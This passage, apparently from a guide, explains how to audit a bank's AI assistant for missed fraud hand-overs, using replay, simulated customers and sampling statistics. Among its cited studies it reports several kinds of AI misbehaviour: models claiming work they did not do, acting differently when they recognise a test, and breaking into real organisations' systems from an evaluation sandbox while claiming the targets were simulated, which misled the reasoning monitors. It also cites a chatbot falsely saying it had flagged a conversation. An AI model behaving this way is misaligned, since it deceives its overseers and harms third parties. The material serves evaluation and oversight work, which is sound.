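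The passing criterion comes from the rule. The assistant passes the Lisbon scenario if a case about this payment appears in the test queue by the second reply and the assistant tells the customer. Anthropic considers a criterion clear if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. It also recommends keeping a reference solution, a known correct response that passes. Huang and colleagues add the opposite check, that an agent must fail if it does nothing. This check matters especially for missed actions, because a test that inaction can pass would never detect them.

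Faulty tests can make a good model look bad. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then fixed grading mistakes and unclear tasks and used less restrictive agent software, and the score rose to 95%. Anthropic says a task that no model ever passes is usually broken.

Anthropic also prefers to grade the outcome rather than the path, because agents often find valid routes that the designers did not expect. This works for hand-overs, where the outcome is a case in the queue. It works less well when the expected action is a step on the path. An assistant that quotes the correct overdraft fee from memory passes a test of the outcome, even though it skipped the search that would protect the customer if the fee changed. The bank can change the fee in the test price list so that only an assistant that searches gives the right answer.

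### Running each scenario many times

A model can respond differently each time it receives the same conversation, so a single miss or pass may be chance. If the assistant already hands over the Lisbon case in 70% of runs, a single run after a useless change has a 70% chance of passing, and the engineer may conclude that the change worked. Ten runs would all pass only about 3% of the time.

Anthropic distinguishes the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds from the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three runs in a row only 42% of the time. The agent usually gets one attempt to help a customer with fraud on their account, so the bank should look at the share of runs that pass and worry about any scenario where it is well below 100%.

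Engineers also need to run the old version of the assistant on each scenario. Suppose the assistant has a 30% chance of missing any fraud report, whatever its kind. If engineers replay the 54 missed sessions without changing anything, about 16 will be missed again and 38 will appear to be fixed. This apparent improvement comes entirely from choosing sessions that failed. Comparing the old and new versions on the same scenarios, with the same number of runs, removes this effect.

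If the old version passes all 20 runs, its true miss rate on that scenario is probably below 14%. The original miss may have been bad luck, or the scenario may lack whatever caused it, such as a tool that failed to load. Either way, the scenario is a poor test of whether a change to the instructions has helped.

Running one conversation repeatedly shows little about how the assistant would handle others. The bank can add variants of each scenario, for example by changing the payment to a subscription or a cash withdrawal and by having the customer mention it in passing. Without these, engineers may end up with an assistant that recognises little besides disputed payments abroad.

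The same risk is a reason to hide some scenarios from the people who tune the assistant. The advice on hamel.dev is to do this for automated judges, which can do well on the examples used to adjust them and poorly on new ones, and it applies equally to the assistant. Whoever maintains the bank could set aside a third of its scenarios before any tuning starts. Scenarios built from the same session should be either all hidden or all visible, since an engineer who has seen one has nearly seen the others. Once engineers have studied a failure on a hidden scenario, a new scenario from the next audit should replace it in the hidden set.

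Scenarios that the assistant always passes stop helping engineers choose between improvements, but they can still reveal a fault that comes back. Anthropic moves such tests into a regression suite, where nearly everything should pass and a fall in the score means something has broken. hamel.dev suggests running these tests less often or retiring them if they are expensive and the failure would do little harm.

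### Cases where the action is not due

If every scenario calls for a hand-over, an assistant that hands over every conversation will score 100%. Anthropic faced this problem when it built tests for web search in Claude.ai. Claude was supposed to search for things like the weather and answer questions like who founded Apple from memory. Testing only the first kind of question would have favoured a model that searched for almost everything. The team tested both kinds and revised the instructions and the tests many times before it found a good balance between searching too rarely and too often.

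The bank should pair each scenario with a case that differs as little as possible but does not call for a hand-over. In the Lisbon conversation, the customer's fourth message could become "oh, that's my daughter's school trip". The bank must then reverse the test's checks, so that an assistant passes if it answers politely and fails if it hands over the case. If the assistant gives the same response to both versions, it is probably reacting to the word "Lisbon" or the foreign payment rather than to what the customer said.

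*Pioneer Agent* (2026), a paper on retraining small deployed models, pairs each set of failures with a set 30% to 100% as large of cases the model already handled correctly. This checks whether a repair has broken something that used to work, but randomly chosen successes will rarely be as close to the boundary as the bank's matched cases.

Both kinds are useful, because even a low rate of needless hand-overs matters in ordinary sessions. If the new assistant hands over 1% of the 99,000 monthly sessions without a fraud report, the fraud team will receive 990 needless cases, about as many as the real reports. Twenty matched cases are too few to detect a rate that low. The bank would have to replay at least 300 ordinary sessions without seeing a needless hand-over to be reasonably sure the rate was below 1%.

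### OpenAI's replay of real conversations

OpenAI has developed replay further than any other group that has published results. Williams and colleagues use it to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. They choose messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the new model write the next response. They then search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, finalize the instructions for the automated judges, and estimate how often each known kind occurs. After release, they apply the same judges to real conversations with the new model and compare the observed rates with their estimates.

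Scenarios are built from known failures, so they show whether the assistant still makes a particular mistake. Replaying a random sample of real conversations can also show roughly how often it will make that mistake with customers.

Scenarios built from real conversations are also harder for models to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. A model that recognises a test may act more carefully than it would with a customer, so scenarios written from scratch could make misses look rarer than they are.

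The study used roughly 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. OpenAI's main result was that when the rate of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had previously caused trouble.

Those percentages are 12 out of 13 and 7 out of 13, and they cover only forbidden content, such as hate or sexual material. Three of the existing tests' six failures concerned extremism. The tests had found no unsafe extremism responses from either version, so they predicted no change. With smaller changes in forbidden content included, replay was right 20 times out of 27 and the existing tests 16 times. For large changes across all tracked behaviours, replay was right 84% of the time.

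Replay did less well when the researchers compared its predictions for GPT-5.4 with a simpler method, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay was closer for 11 of 20 behaviours but not significantly better overall (*p* = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where rates had changed substantially, but nobody knows before release which rates will change. A team that only wants to estimate next month's rates may therefore do just as well by reusing last month's, while replay is more useful for noticing that something is about to change.

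The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the replay software. The replay software caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live system, the biggest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

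The bank can run the same check before it relies on replay. It knows that its current assistant misses about 30% of hand-overs in live sessions. If that assistant misses only 10% when the bank replays those sessions, something in the test set-up differs from the live product, and predictions for a new version will probably be wrong.

It is still unclear whether the method works for missed actions. Williams and colleagues mostly tracked wrongful actions, and the closest behaviour to an omission was claiming to have finished a task without doing so. Replay predicted 281 cases per 100,000 responses. The real rate was 259, so the prediction was good, but the previous model's rate of 256 was closer. A judge can also detect this behaviour from the false statement, whereas many missed hand-overs leave no such evidence.

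The judges also graded only the final response. The researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated more of the conversation, but they were not looking for actions with a deadline several messages later. If a new assistant asks a sensible question and hands over the case after the answer, a one-response replay will count that as a miss. The bank should test the method by predicting a new version's miss rate and comparing the prediction with an audit after release.

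### Simulated customers

A model can play the customer when a test needs several messages. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026) describes how the Brazilian digital bank Nubank does this for an agent that handles payment card problems. A simulator called Snowglobe simulates customers who reply to what the agent writes. It also intercepts the agent's tool calls and returns plausible results, so the tests never touch real accounts.

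Nubank used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to compare 29 set-ups with different models and settings. The tests caught tool-call failures and a serving set-up that had no tool-call parser. That set-up would have given customers an agent that could write fluent replies but could not take any action. The researchers do not report how many failures of this kind they found.

Simulation also let Nubank find a clear omission without exposing customers to it. The bank tested a model called Nemotron with its reasoning step off and on. The model fetched the record it needed for the task in 16% of conversations without reasoning and in 94% with it.

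The simulated customers wrote a median of 111 words over six messages, compared with 19 words over three messages for real customers. Nearly a quarter of real customers sent only one message, which gave the agent only one chance to act. Longer explanations make it easier for the agent to recognise an opportunity to act, so such tests probably underestimate miss rates.

The simulation's ranking of versions was more reliable than its rates. Across four versions of an earlier agent, it correctly identified the best and worst but swapped the middle two. Four versions are too few to show how often it would rank versions correctly, and Nubank still tests promising versions on some real customers before a full release.

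Nubank revised the agent's instructions to reduce needless transfers to a person, which fell from 22.4% of simulated conversations to 16.0%. In a live trial, the new agent resolved more sessions without a request for human help than its predecessor, and customers were more willing to recommend it. Neither measure would reliably reveal missed transfers, which satisfied customers may not notice. A bank that tunes its assistant this way also needs scenarios that test for missed transfers.

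### What mocked tools leave untested

A *mocked* tool returns a made-up result without doing anything. Alcobaça and colleagues note that their mocked tools could not test how the bank's own systems behave, how long they take to respond, whether changes persist, or what side effects occur. For example, a mocked hand-over tool may report success every time, even if the real one drops every tenth case.

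More realistic mocks solve only part of this problem. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a model invent the tool results, giving it the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, past tool results and read-only access to network services. A second model, shown a real and a simulated session, mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Results that look real to a model may still differ from what the live system would have returned.

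What the bank needs in its test therefore depends on the cause of the miss.

| Why no case reached the fraud team | What a test needs to reveal it |
|---|---|
| The assistant never attempted the hand-over | The real conversation, instructions and list of tools, with mocked results |
| The surrounding software lost the attempt | The same serving software, settings and parser as the live product |
| The hand-over ran but had no effect | The real queue or an accurate test copy |

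Most scenarios can use mocked tools, because most of the bank's misses are hand-overs that the assistant never attempted. For the rest, the bank can send a few planted fraud reports through the live product after each release and ask the fraud team whether they arrived.

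## How often should the audit be repeated, and how can it show that a change worked?

How soon the bank's reviewers notice a new kind of miss depends on how many real sessions they read and how often.

### How long a new lapse can go unnoticed

Suppose a change to the assistant introduces a new kind of miss in 0.5% of sessions. Each week the reviewers read 200 random sessions, and they recognise every miss they read. The chance that none of the 200 contains the new miss is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the reviewers have a 63% chance of seeing an example in the first week. If the lapse affects a share *p* of sessions and the reviewers read *n* sessions a week, the chance that they have seen at least one example after *k* weeks is

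1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *k*).

After three weeks this gives 95%. Rarer lapses take much longer to appear.

| Share of sessions affected | Seen after one week | After three weeks | After ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 45% | 86% |
| 0.05% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

If the reviewers overlook one in five misses, they have a lower chance of seeing the 0.5% lapse, 55% after one week and 91% after three.

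Reading 800 sessions every four weeks takes the same work as reading 200 a week, but reviewers will usually find a lapse later. If the lapse begins just after an audit, weekly reviewers will first see it after 1.6 weeks on average, and four-weekly reviewers after 4.1 weeks. The lapse affects 125 of the bank's roughly 25,000 sessions a week, so about 200 sessions go wrong before weekly reviewers see it and about 510 before four-weekly reviewers do. The bank can choose its interval by deciding how many failed sessions it is willing to accept before reviewers find a lapse.

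Reviewers may need more than one example to recognise a pattern. If they need three, they have a 58% chance of noticing the lapse within three weeks. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 1,260 sessions, which takes more than six weeks.

Williams and colleagues made a similar allowance when they searched ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their automated audit would detect a new kind once it had appeared ten times. A behaviour that appears ten times on average will appear fewer than ten times in nearly half of samples, so they required an average of about 20. With a sample of roughly 700,000 responses, they could expect to find any new behaviour that occurred at least three times per 100,000 responses.

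Weekly random reading is a poor way to notice that a known miss has become more common. The bank's weekly sample of 200 sessions contains 0.6 missed hand-overs on average. If the rate doubled, the average would rise to 1.2, and most weeks would look no different. To track known misses, the bank needs the larger sample of sessions that its screen marks.

### Why the bank needs both fixed dates and triggers

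The bank should also audit whenever it changes the assistant. A new model can affect every expected action, so it calls for a full audit. After the bank adds a tool, reviewers can concentrate on sessions where the assistant might have used it instead of the hand-over. A new policy can change what counts as a miss. For example, if the bank decides that the fraud team should also handle suspicious direct debits, failing to hand one over starts to count as a miss.

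These triggers work only if someone knows about the change and sees that it matters. At Brigham and Women's Hospital, nobody connected a new drug code with the thyroid reminder that depended on it. An audit right after the change would have found nothing, because the fault had no visible effect for a year. Audits on fixed dates catch such slow faults, as well as changes outside the bank, such as a new scam that customers describe in unfamiliar words.

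Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour can change considerably without a new model. For about 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, they compared how much the weekly rate varied within a deployment with how much it changed from one deployment to the next. The variation within a deployment was larger for the median behaviour, but the changes between deployments were larger for the behaviours that varied most. Auditing only at releases would therefore miss much of the ordinary variation, and auditing only on fixed dates might delay finding the biggest jumps.

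OpenAI also changed the models' instructions and other settings during these deployments, so some of the variation within a deployment may come from unannounced changes rather than from users. Some may also be chance, because the GPT-5 sample averaged about 14,000 conversations a week, and a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 responses would appear only once or twice in that many. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for missed actions.

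The bank should be wary of comparing one week before a change with one week after it. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured two weeks, starting seven days after release. The bank could check a few dozen marked sessions for serious failures in the first days, then repeat the full audit over several weeks that include weekends and a payday.

### Comparing two audits

Suppose engineers rewrite the assistant's instructions to state clearly when it must hand over a disputed payment. Before the change, the reviewers' sample of marked sessions contained 180 fraud reports, and the assistant missed 54 of them (30%). A fresh sample taken after the change also contains 180 reports, and the assistant misses 36 (20%).

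The 95% interval for the difference between two independent samples is approximately

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the miss rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of opportunities. For the bank this gives 10 ± 8.9 percentage points, so the fall is plausibly between about 1 point and 19 points. With 1,000 fraud reports a month, the bank would avoid about 100 misses, but the true number could be as low as 11 or as high as 189.

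The bank was slightly lucky to get a clear answer, because with 180 opportunities in each sample, a real fall from 30% to 20% gives an interval above zero only about 60% of the time. For an 80% chance, reviewers would need about 290 opportunities in each sample, so they would have to read nearly 1,000 marked sessions before the change and as many after it. To detect a fall from 30% to 25% as reliably, they would need about 1,250 opportunities in each sample, more than the assistant receives in a month. A small improvement may therefore take several months to confirm, and an interval that includes zero does not prove that the change failed.

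It also helps to write down the planned comparison before looking at the results. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their list of behaviours, measurement period and statistical tests before they examined the results for GPT-5.4. They later found a coding error that had made the older tests look less accurate. Correcting it weakened the evidence that replay gave better estimates, from *p* = 0.006 to *p* = 0.047. A smaller *p* means chance is a less likely explanation. Because they had fixed the test in advance, readers can see what the correction changed.

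### What the improvement costs

The new instructions will probably also make the assistant hand over more cases that do not need it. If needless hand-overs rise from 0.5% to 1% of the 99,000 monthly sessions without a fraud report, the fraud team receives 990 needless cases a month instead of 495. That is roughly five extra cases for each of the about 100 misses the bank has avoided.

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a needless hand-over, the 100 avoided misses prevent 2,000 units of harm and the extra cases add 495, so the trade is a good one. The change breaks even at about 25 avoided misses, a fall of 2.5 points. But the interval starts at about 1 point, so the re-audit does not quite rule out that the change does more harm than good.

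The fraud team's workload would also grow by half, from 1,195 to 1,790 cases a month, and the share of real reports in its queue would drop from 59% to 45%. If the team then took longer to reach each customer, real victims would lose some of the benefit.

Needless hand-overs are easier to measure than misses because each one leaves a case in the queue. The bank already knows the total number of cases, so reviewers can read a random 300 and estimate the number of needless ones to within about 100. If they read random sessions instead, they would need about 4,700 from each month to tell a rate of 0.5% from 1%.

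### False signs of success

A miss rate can fall after a change that did nothing, often because of *regression to the mean*: an unusually high measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. If the true rate stays at 30%, audits of 180 opportunities will usually give results between 23% and 37%. Suppose the bank rewrites the instructions only when an audit finds 35% or more. The next audit will still find 30% on average, so the rewrite will seem, on average, to have cut the rate by at least five points. The bank can avoid this by taking a fresh baseline after it decides to act but before it makes the change, or by averaging several earlier audits. The same caution applies to the largest group in last month's miss log, which may have been largest by chance.

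Misses may also have fallen because the mix of reports changed. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 fraud reports are plain statements, of which the assistant misses 20%, and 400 are vague ones, of which it misses 45%, for a total of 300 misses. The next month, a news story about card fraud leads more customers to say plainly what happened, so 800 reports are plain and 200 are vague. The assistant misses the same share of each kind, but the total falls to 250. To check for this, reviewers can compare the miss rate for each kind of report across the two months, then recalculate the second month's overall rate using the first month's mix.

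The measured rate can also fall because the judge has become worse at spotting misses. If reviewers who used to recognise 90% of misses now recognise only 60%, a constant true rate of about 33% will appear to fall from 30% to 20%, the same drop as in the bank's re-audit. The bank should have the same people or the same automated judge assess both samples, mixed together and with the dates hidden. When OpenAI changed its automated judges, Williams and colleagues recalculated GPT-5's old test results before comparing them with those of later models.

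Some results are reported with no comparison at all. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) cites the company's first report on teenage users, which found that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes. Many conversations end within five minutes anyway, so the effect of the reminders is unknown without the same figure for similar conversations that had no reminder.

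A randomised release deals with several of these problems. The bank gives the new instructions to a random half of its customers, keeps the old ones for the rest, and audits both groups over the same weeks, so any change in the season, the news or the reviewers affects both groups. The bank should randomise by customer rather than by session, so that returning customers get the same version each time. Half the customers keep an assistant that probably misses more fraud reports while the trial runs, so it should run only as long as the bank needs to get a useful answer.

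### Why the new scenarios cannot replace a fresh sample

The engineers may also have tuned the assistant to the scenarios. If it used to pass 40% of them and now passes 95%, it handles those conversations better, but the bank still doesn't know how often customers write something similar or whether the new wording has caused a different kind of miss. Wu's checks had the same limit, since those added after each incident would probably stop a repeat but hadn't prevented the first occurrence.

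Results on tests built from past failures can move in the opposite direction from real use. Williams and colleagues report that on OpenAI's tests of this kind, the share of unsafe replies about sexual content fell from 6.6% for GPT-5.1 to 3.9% for GPT-5.2. Replaying ordinary conversations also pointed to a fall. But measurements after release showed that forbidden sexual content in real conversations rose from 53 to 89 cases per 100,000 responses.

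The scenario results are a good basis for deciding whether to release a change. To find out whether the change reduced misses for customers, reviewers have to sample sessions that took place after the release.

### OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations

OpenAI has published a before-and-after measurement of this kind. On 3 October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the updated model with the 15 August version. It reports an estimate of how much less often responses in live conversations fell short of the company's written standards. The estimated reduction was 65% for difficult mental health conversations, mainly those with signs of psychosis or mania, 65% for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for those involving unhealthy emotional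 reliance on the chatbot.

These figures are not miss rates, because a response could fall short either by leaving something out, such as a crisis helpline, or by doing something wrong, such as agreeing with a delusion. The company also reported each reduction without the underlying rates. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, which would involve very different numbers of people. It published no uncertainty intervals for the reductions, and the update had been live for only 24 days when the figures appeared.

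These conversations are also rare. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of weekly active users. For suicide, the figures were 0.05% of messages and 0.15% of users. The company says it had to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

False alarms can make an improvement look smaller than it is. If real failures fell from 100 to 35 while false alarms stayed at 50, the total count would fall from 150 to 85, a drop of 43% when real failures had dropped by 65%. The estimated improvement would be too large if the new model's failures were harder to detect than the old one's.

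OpenAI also scored both versions on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations in each area.

| Area | Estimated fall in real use | Test replies that met the standard, August and October | Fall in test failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% and 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% and 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% and 97% | 94% |

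In two of the three areas, the improvement was larger on the tests than in real use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which gives similar mental health scores of 0.273 and 0.926, suggests a reason. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

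Clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard for judging replies is uncertain. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model, but this is a separate comparison from the one with the August version. It is also unclear how much the new model contributed to the self-harm result, because OpenAI credits additional safeguards too. Around the same time, OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Its October figures do not include how often people who were not in distress received needless crisis advice.

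OpenAI cautioned that later measurements might not be comparable, and it does not appear to have published a direct follow-up. The closest figures come from Williams and colleagues, who measured related behaviours in live conversations with two later models.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, cases per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.4, cases per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 5.2 |
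| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 3.7 |

The first and third rows rest on a few dozen cases or fewer per model, so those differences could easily be chance. The rise in emotional dependence is too large to be chance, and the rate is far above the 10.6 cases the researchers forecast from replays before looking at the live results. However, these models are ChatGPT's slower "Thinking" versions, while the October update changed the default model. The categories also describe harmful replies, so a reply that only left out a helpline would not count.

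Most later figures come from staged tests, and none of the results below shows how often the chatbot now fails people in real conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. In a check for side effects, users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the new safety notes. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a public test that covers everyday problems as well as emergencies. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, relaying a Wall Street Journal article, reports that newer models followed OpenAI's policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

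### Searching old sessions for a newly discovered fault

When reviewers discover a new kind of miss, they can also search stored sessions to learn when it began and whom it affected. Anthropic ran a large search of this kind in July 2026, but it looked for wrongful actions in tests rather than omissions in ordinary use.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached Hugging Face's real systems. Anthropic began checking its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 stored runs in which Claude might have had internet access. In these exercises, Claude had to break into a made-up network and find hidden text. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

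By the day after the review began, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest was in April. The company reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Anthropic found them because it had learned from another company's disclosure what to look for.

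Even so, the first search relied on an AI agent to look through the records and left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, first scanning for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then having Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

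The bank would have a harder search, because a missed hand-over leaves nothing like a web address for a scan to match. It would have to find every case that met the condition for a hand-over, such as a customer disputing a cash withdrawal, and then check which of those cases reached the fraud team. It should judge old sessions by the rule in force at the time, but it can use the current rule to decide which customers to contact. If the misses began in the week of a software update, that timing is a strong clue to the cause.

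The first explanation of an incident may need revising. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, partly because Claude had often written that it believed the targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company should not have based such strong claims on the model's own statements.

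Auditors can also test new monitoring on old incidents. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the stored transcripts, those designed to block dangerous actions as they happened reliably caught the behaviour. Separate monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident Anthropic considered most worrying, because the model's written claims that it was in a simulation misled them. The bank can test its own judge the same way, on old sessions in which the assistant confidently explained why no hand-over was necessary.

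## Who can review real sessions, and what stays out of their sight?

To judge whether the assistant missed a hand-over, a reviewer needs the customer's whole conversation, the results of the tool calls and sometimes the customer's earlier sessions. These records may show what the customer owes, or that a payment they don't recognise went to a clinic. The bank has good reasons to limit who reads them, but each limit means reviewers will fail to find some missed hand-overs.

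Fortune (2025) describes a case where reading the full conversation mattered. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied the full chats of a ChatGPT user named Brooks, who came away from the experience worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder. ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. Anyone who saw only one of those messages might have concluded that the chatbot had escalated the case.

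Companies already pay people to read real conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies, and that they sometimes see whole conversations. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media, which published Cox's article, that it also uses human review. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that summaries from ChatGPT's memory can also add context after usernames are removed, and that opting out does not remove earlier chats that were eligible for review.

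One person who works with the prompts doubted that users imagine a contractor analysing their chats. In Europe, the company that collects the data is responsible for telling users about this, under a 2025 court ruling described in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). A bank that hired outside reviewers should therefore tell its customers itself.

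### What each compromise hides

Operators can protect privacy in several ways and still learn something about missed actions.

| Compromise | What it can show | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Read only the sessions of users who agreed | Whole sessions, in which reviewers can judge each opportunity | Misses among everyone else |
| Remove identifying details before anyone reads | What the customer asked and how the assistant replied | Any deleted fact that the verdict depends on, and links to the customer's other sessions |
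| Have a model judge the sessions and release only totals | The number of flagged sessions, across far more traffic | Whether the flags are right, and how many misses the judge overlooked |
| Release summaries of groups of similar sessions | Which requests are common, and so where opportunities may lie | Whether the assistant acted in a particular session |

Removing details can do more damage to an audit of omissions than to a search for forbidden content. A reviewer can still recognise an insult after the user's name is removed. But if software deletes the merchant, date and place from a disputed payment, the reviewer may not be able to tell whether the customer recognised the payment. Replacing details consistently, such as always writing Porto for Lisbon, preserves more of the meaning.

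Deleting account numbers also stops the bank from checking which customers later disputed a charge by telephone, and this check is one of its few independent counts of fraud reports. A program could run the check first, add a "yes" or "no" to each trace, and then delete the number.

Totals and summaries protect customers better, but somebody still has to read sessions to count the misses the judge overlooks. Summaries are the weakest of the four for this purpose. Because they normally cover what happened, a summary might describe 1,000 conversations about unfamiliar payments without mentioning that 300 lacked a hand-over. If the operator withholds small groups to protect privacy, rare misses will disappear first.

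### Traffic that an audit leaves out

Williams and colleagues combined three of these compromises when they replayed ChatGPT conversations to forecast misbehaviour. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, removed identifying information automatically, and published only totals and comparisons. From their main study they also excluded:

- Temporary Chats
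- OpenAI employees' conversations
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- use through the API, the interface that other companies build their products on
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations with attached files, which their software could not process.

The excluded traffic matters a great deal when looking for missed actions. If the bank had built its assistant on OpenAI's API, none of its sessions could have appeared in the study. The study also excludes coding agents. People may choose a temporary chat for the subjects where a missed warning would do the most harm, though we can't tell from the study whether they do.

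Excluding sessions from review biases the measured miss rate if the assistant performs differently in them. Suppose 200 of the bank's 1,000 monthly fraud reports include a screenshot of a statement, and the assistant misses half of them because it reads pictures poorly. It also misses 200 of the other 800. The true miss rate is 30%, but an audit that excludes sessions with attachments would find 25%. Reviewing more of the eligible sessions would narrow the margin of error without correcting the bias.

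If the bank doesn't know how the assistant handled the 200 excluded reports, it can give a range for the overall rate, as it does for missing logs. Here the range is 20% to 40%. A program can also count hand-overs in the excluded sessions without showing anyone the text. If customers who attach screenshots reach the fraud team much less often than others, the bank has a reason to seek permission to read some of those sessions.

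Employees' sessions are easier to obtain. For a separate test of simulated tools, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI's own staff. But staff may use different software from customers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a fault that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. An experiment running only inside the company and an unrelated change in how the product displayed the model's reasoning both made the fault harder to reproduce. Anthropic plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code.

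### Sessions that engineers cannot open

An earlier set of faults shows how privacy limits can slow an investigation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the software and hardware that serve Claude. They intermittently made its replies worse in August and early September 2025. One bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how load was shared among servers.

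Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic initially could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Engineers could not freely read the affected conversations because Anthropic's privacy and security controls limit their access, especially to conversations that users have not sent in as feedback. The company acknowledged that these controls protect users but keep engineers from examining the interactions they need to identify or reproduce a bug.

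Users noticed that these bugs made replies worse, but many customers never notice a missed hand-over. Allowing reviewers to open sessions mainly after a complaint is a sensible way to protect privacy, but it works far better for faults that users notice than for those they don't.

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and build better tools for investigating feedback without sacrificing privacy. Continuous evaluations could catch a fault that affects test inputs as well as users' requests, but not an omission that nobody had written a test for. In the 2026 case, too, neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the faults at first, and Anthropic said users' reports led it to the faults.

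The bank could divide the work so that fewer people see private details. A small team allowed to read full traces would judge a random sample, while engineers would receive only the miss log's description of the problem and an edited scenario. The bank should record each time a reviewer opens a session, and customers should be able to learn that these reviews happen.

### Public conversations as a substitute

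Outside researchers usually cannot get even an edited sample of a company's traffic. OpenAI tested whether these researchers could instead use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's participants received free access to older ChatGPT models and explicitly agreed to have their chats released without identifying details.

Williams and colleagues had three newer models rewrite the final reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in live ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from replaying recent private conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

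An average error can make single predictions look more reliable than they are. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and found that 95% of the predictions were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. If the prediction from WildChat were 10 cases per 100,000 responses, the live product might have anywhere from about one to 110. This accuracy is enough to distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but not to tell whether a company has halved its miss rate.

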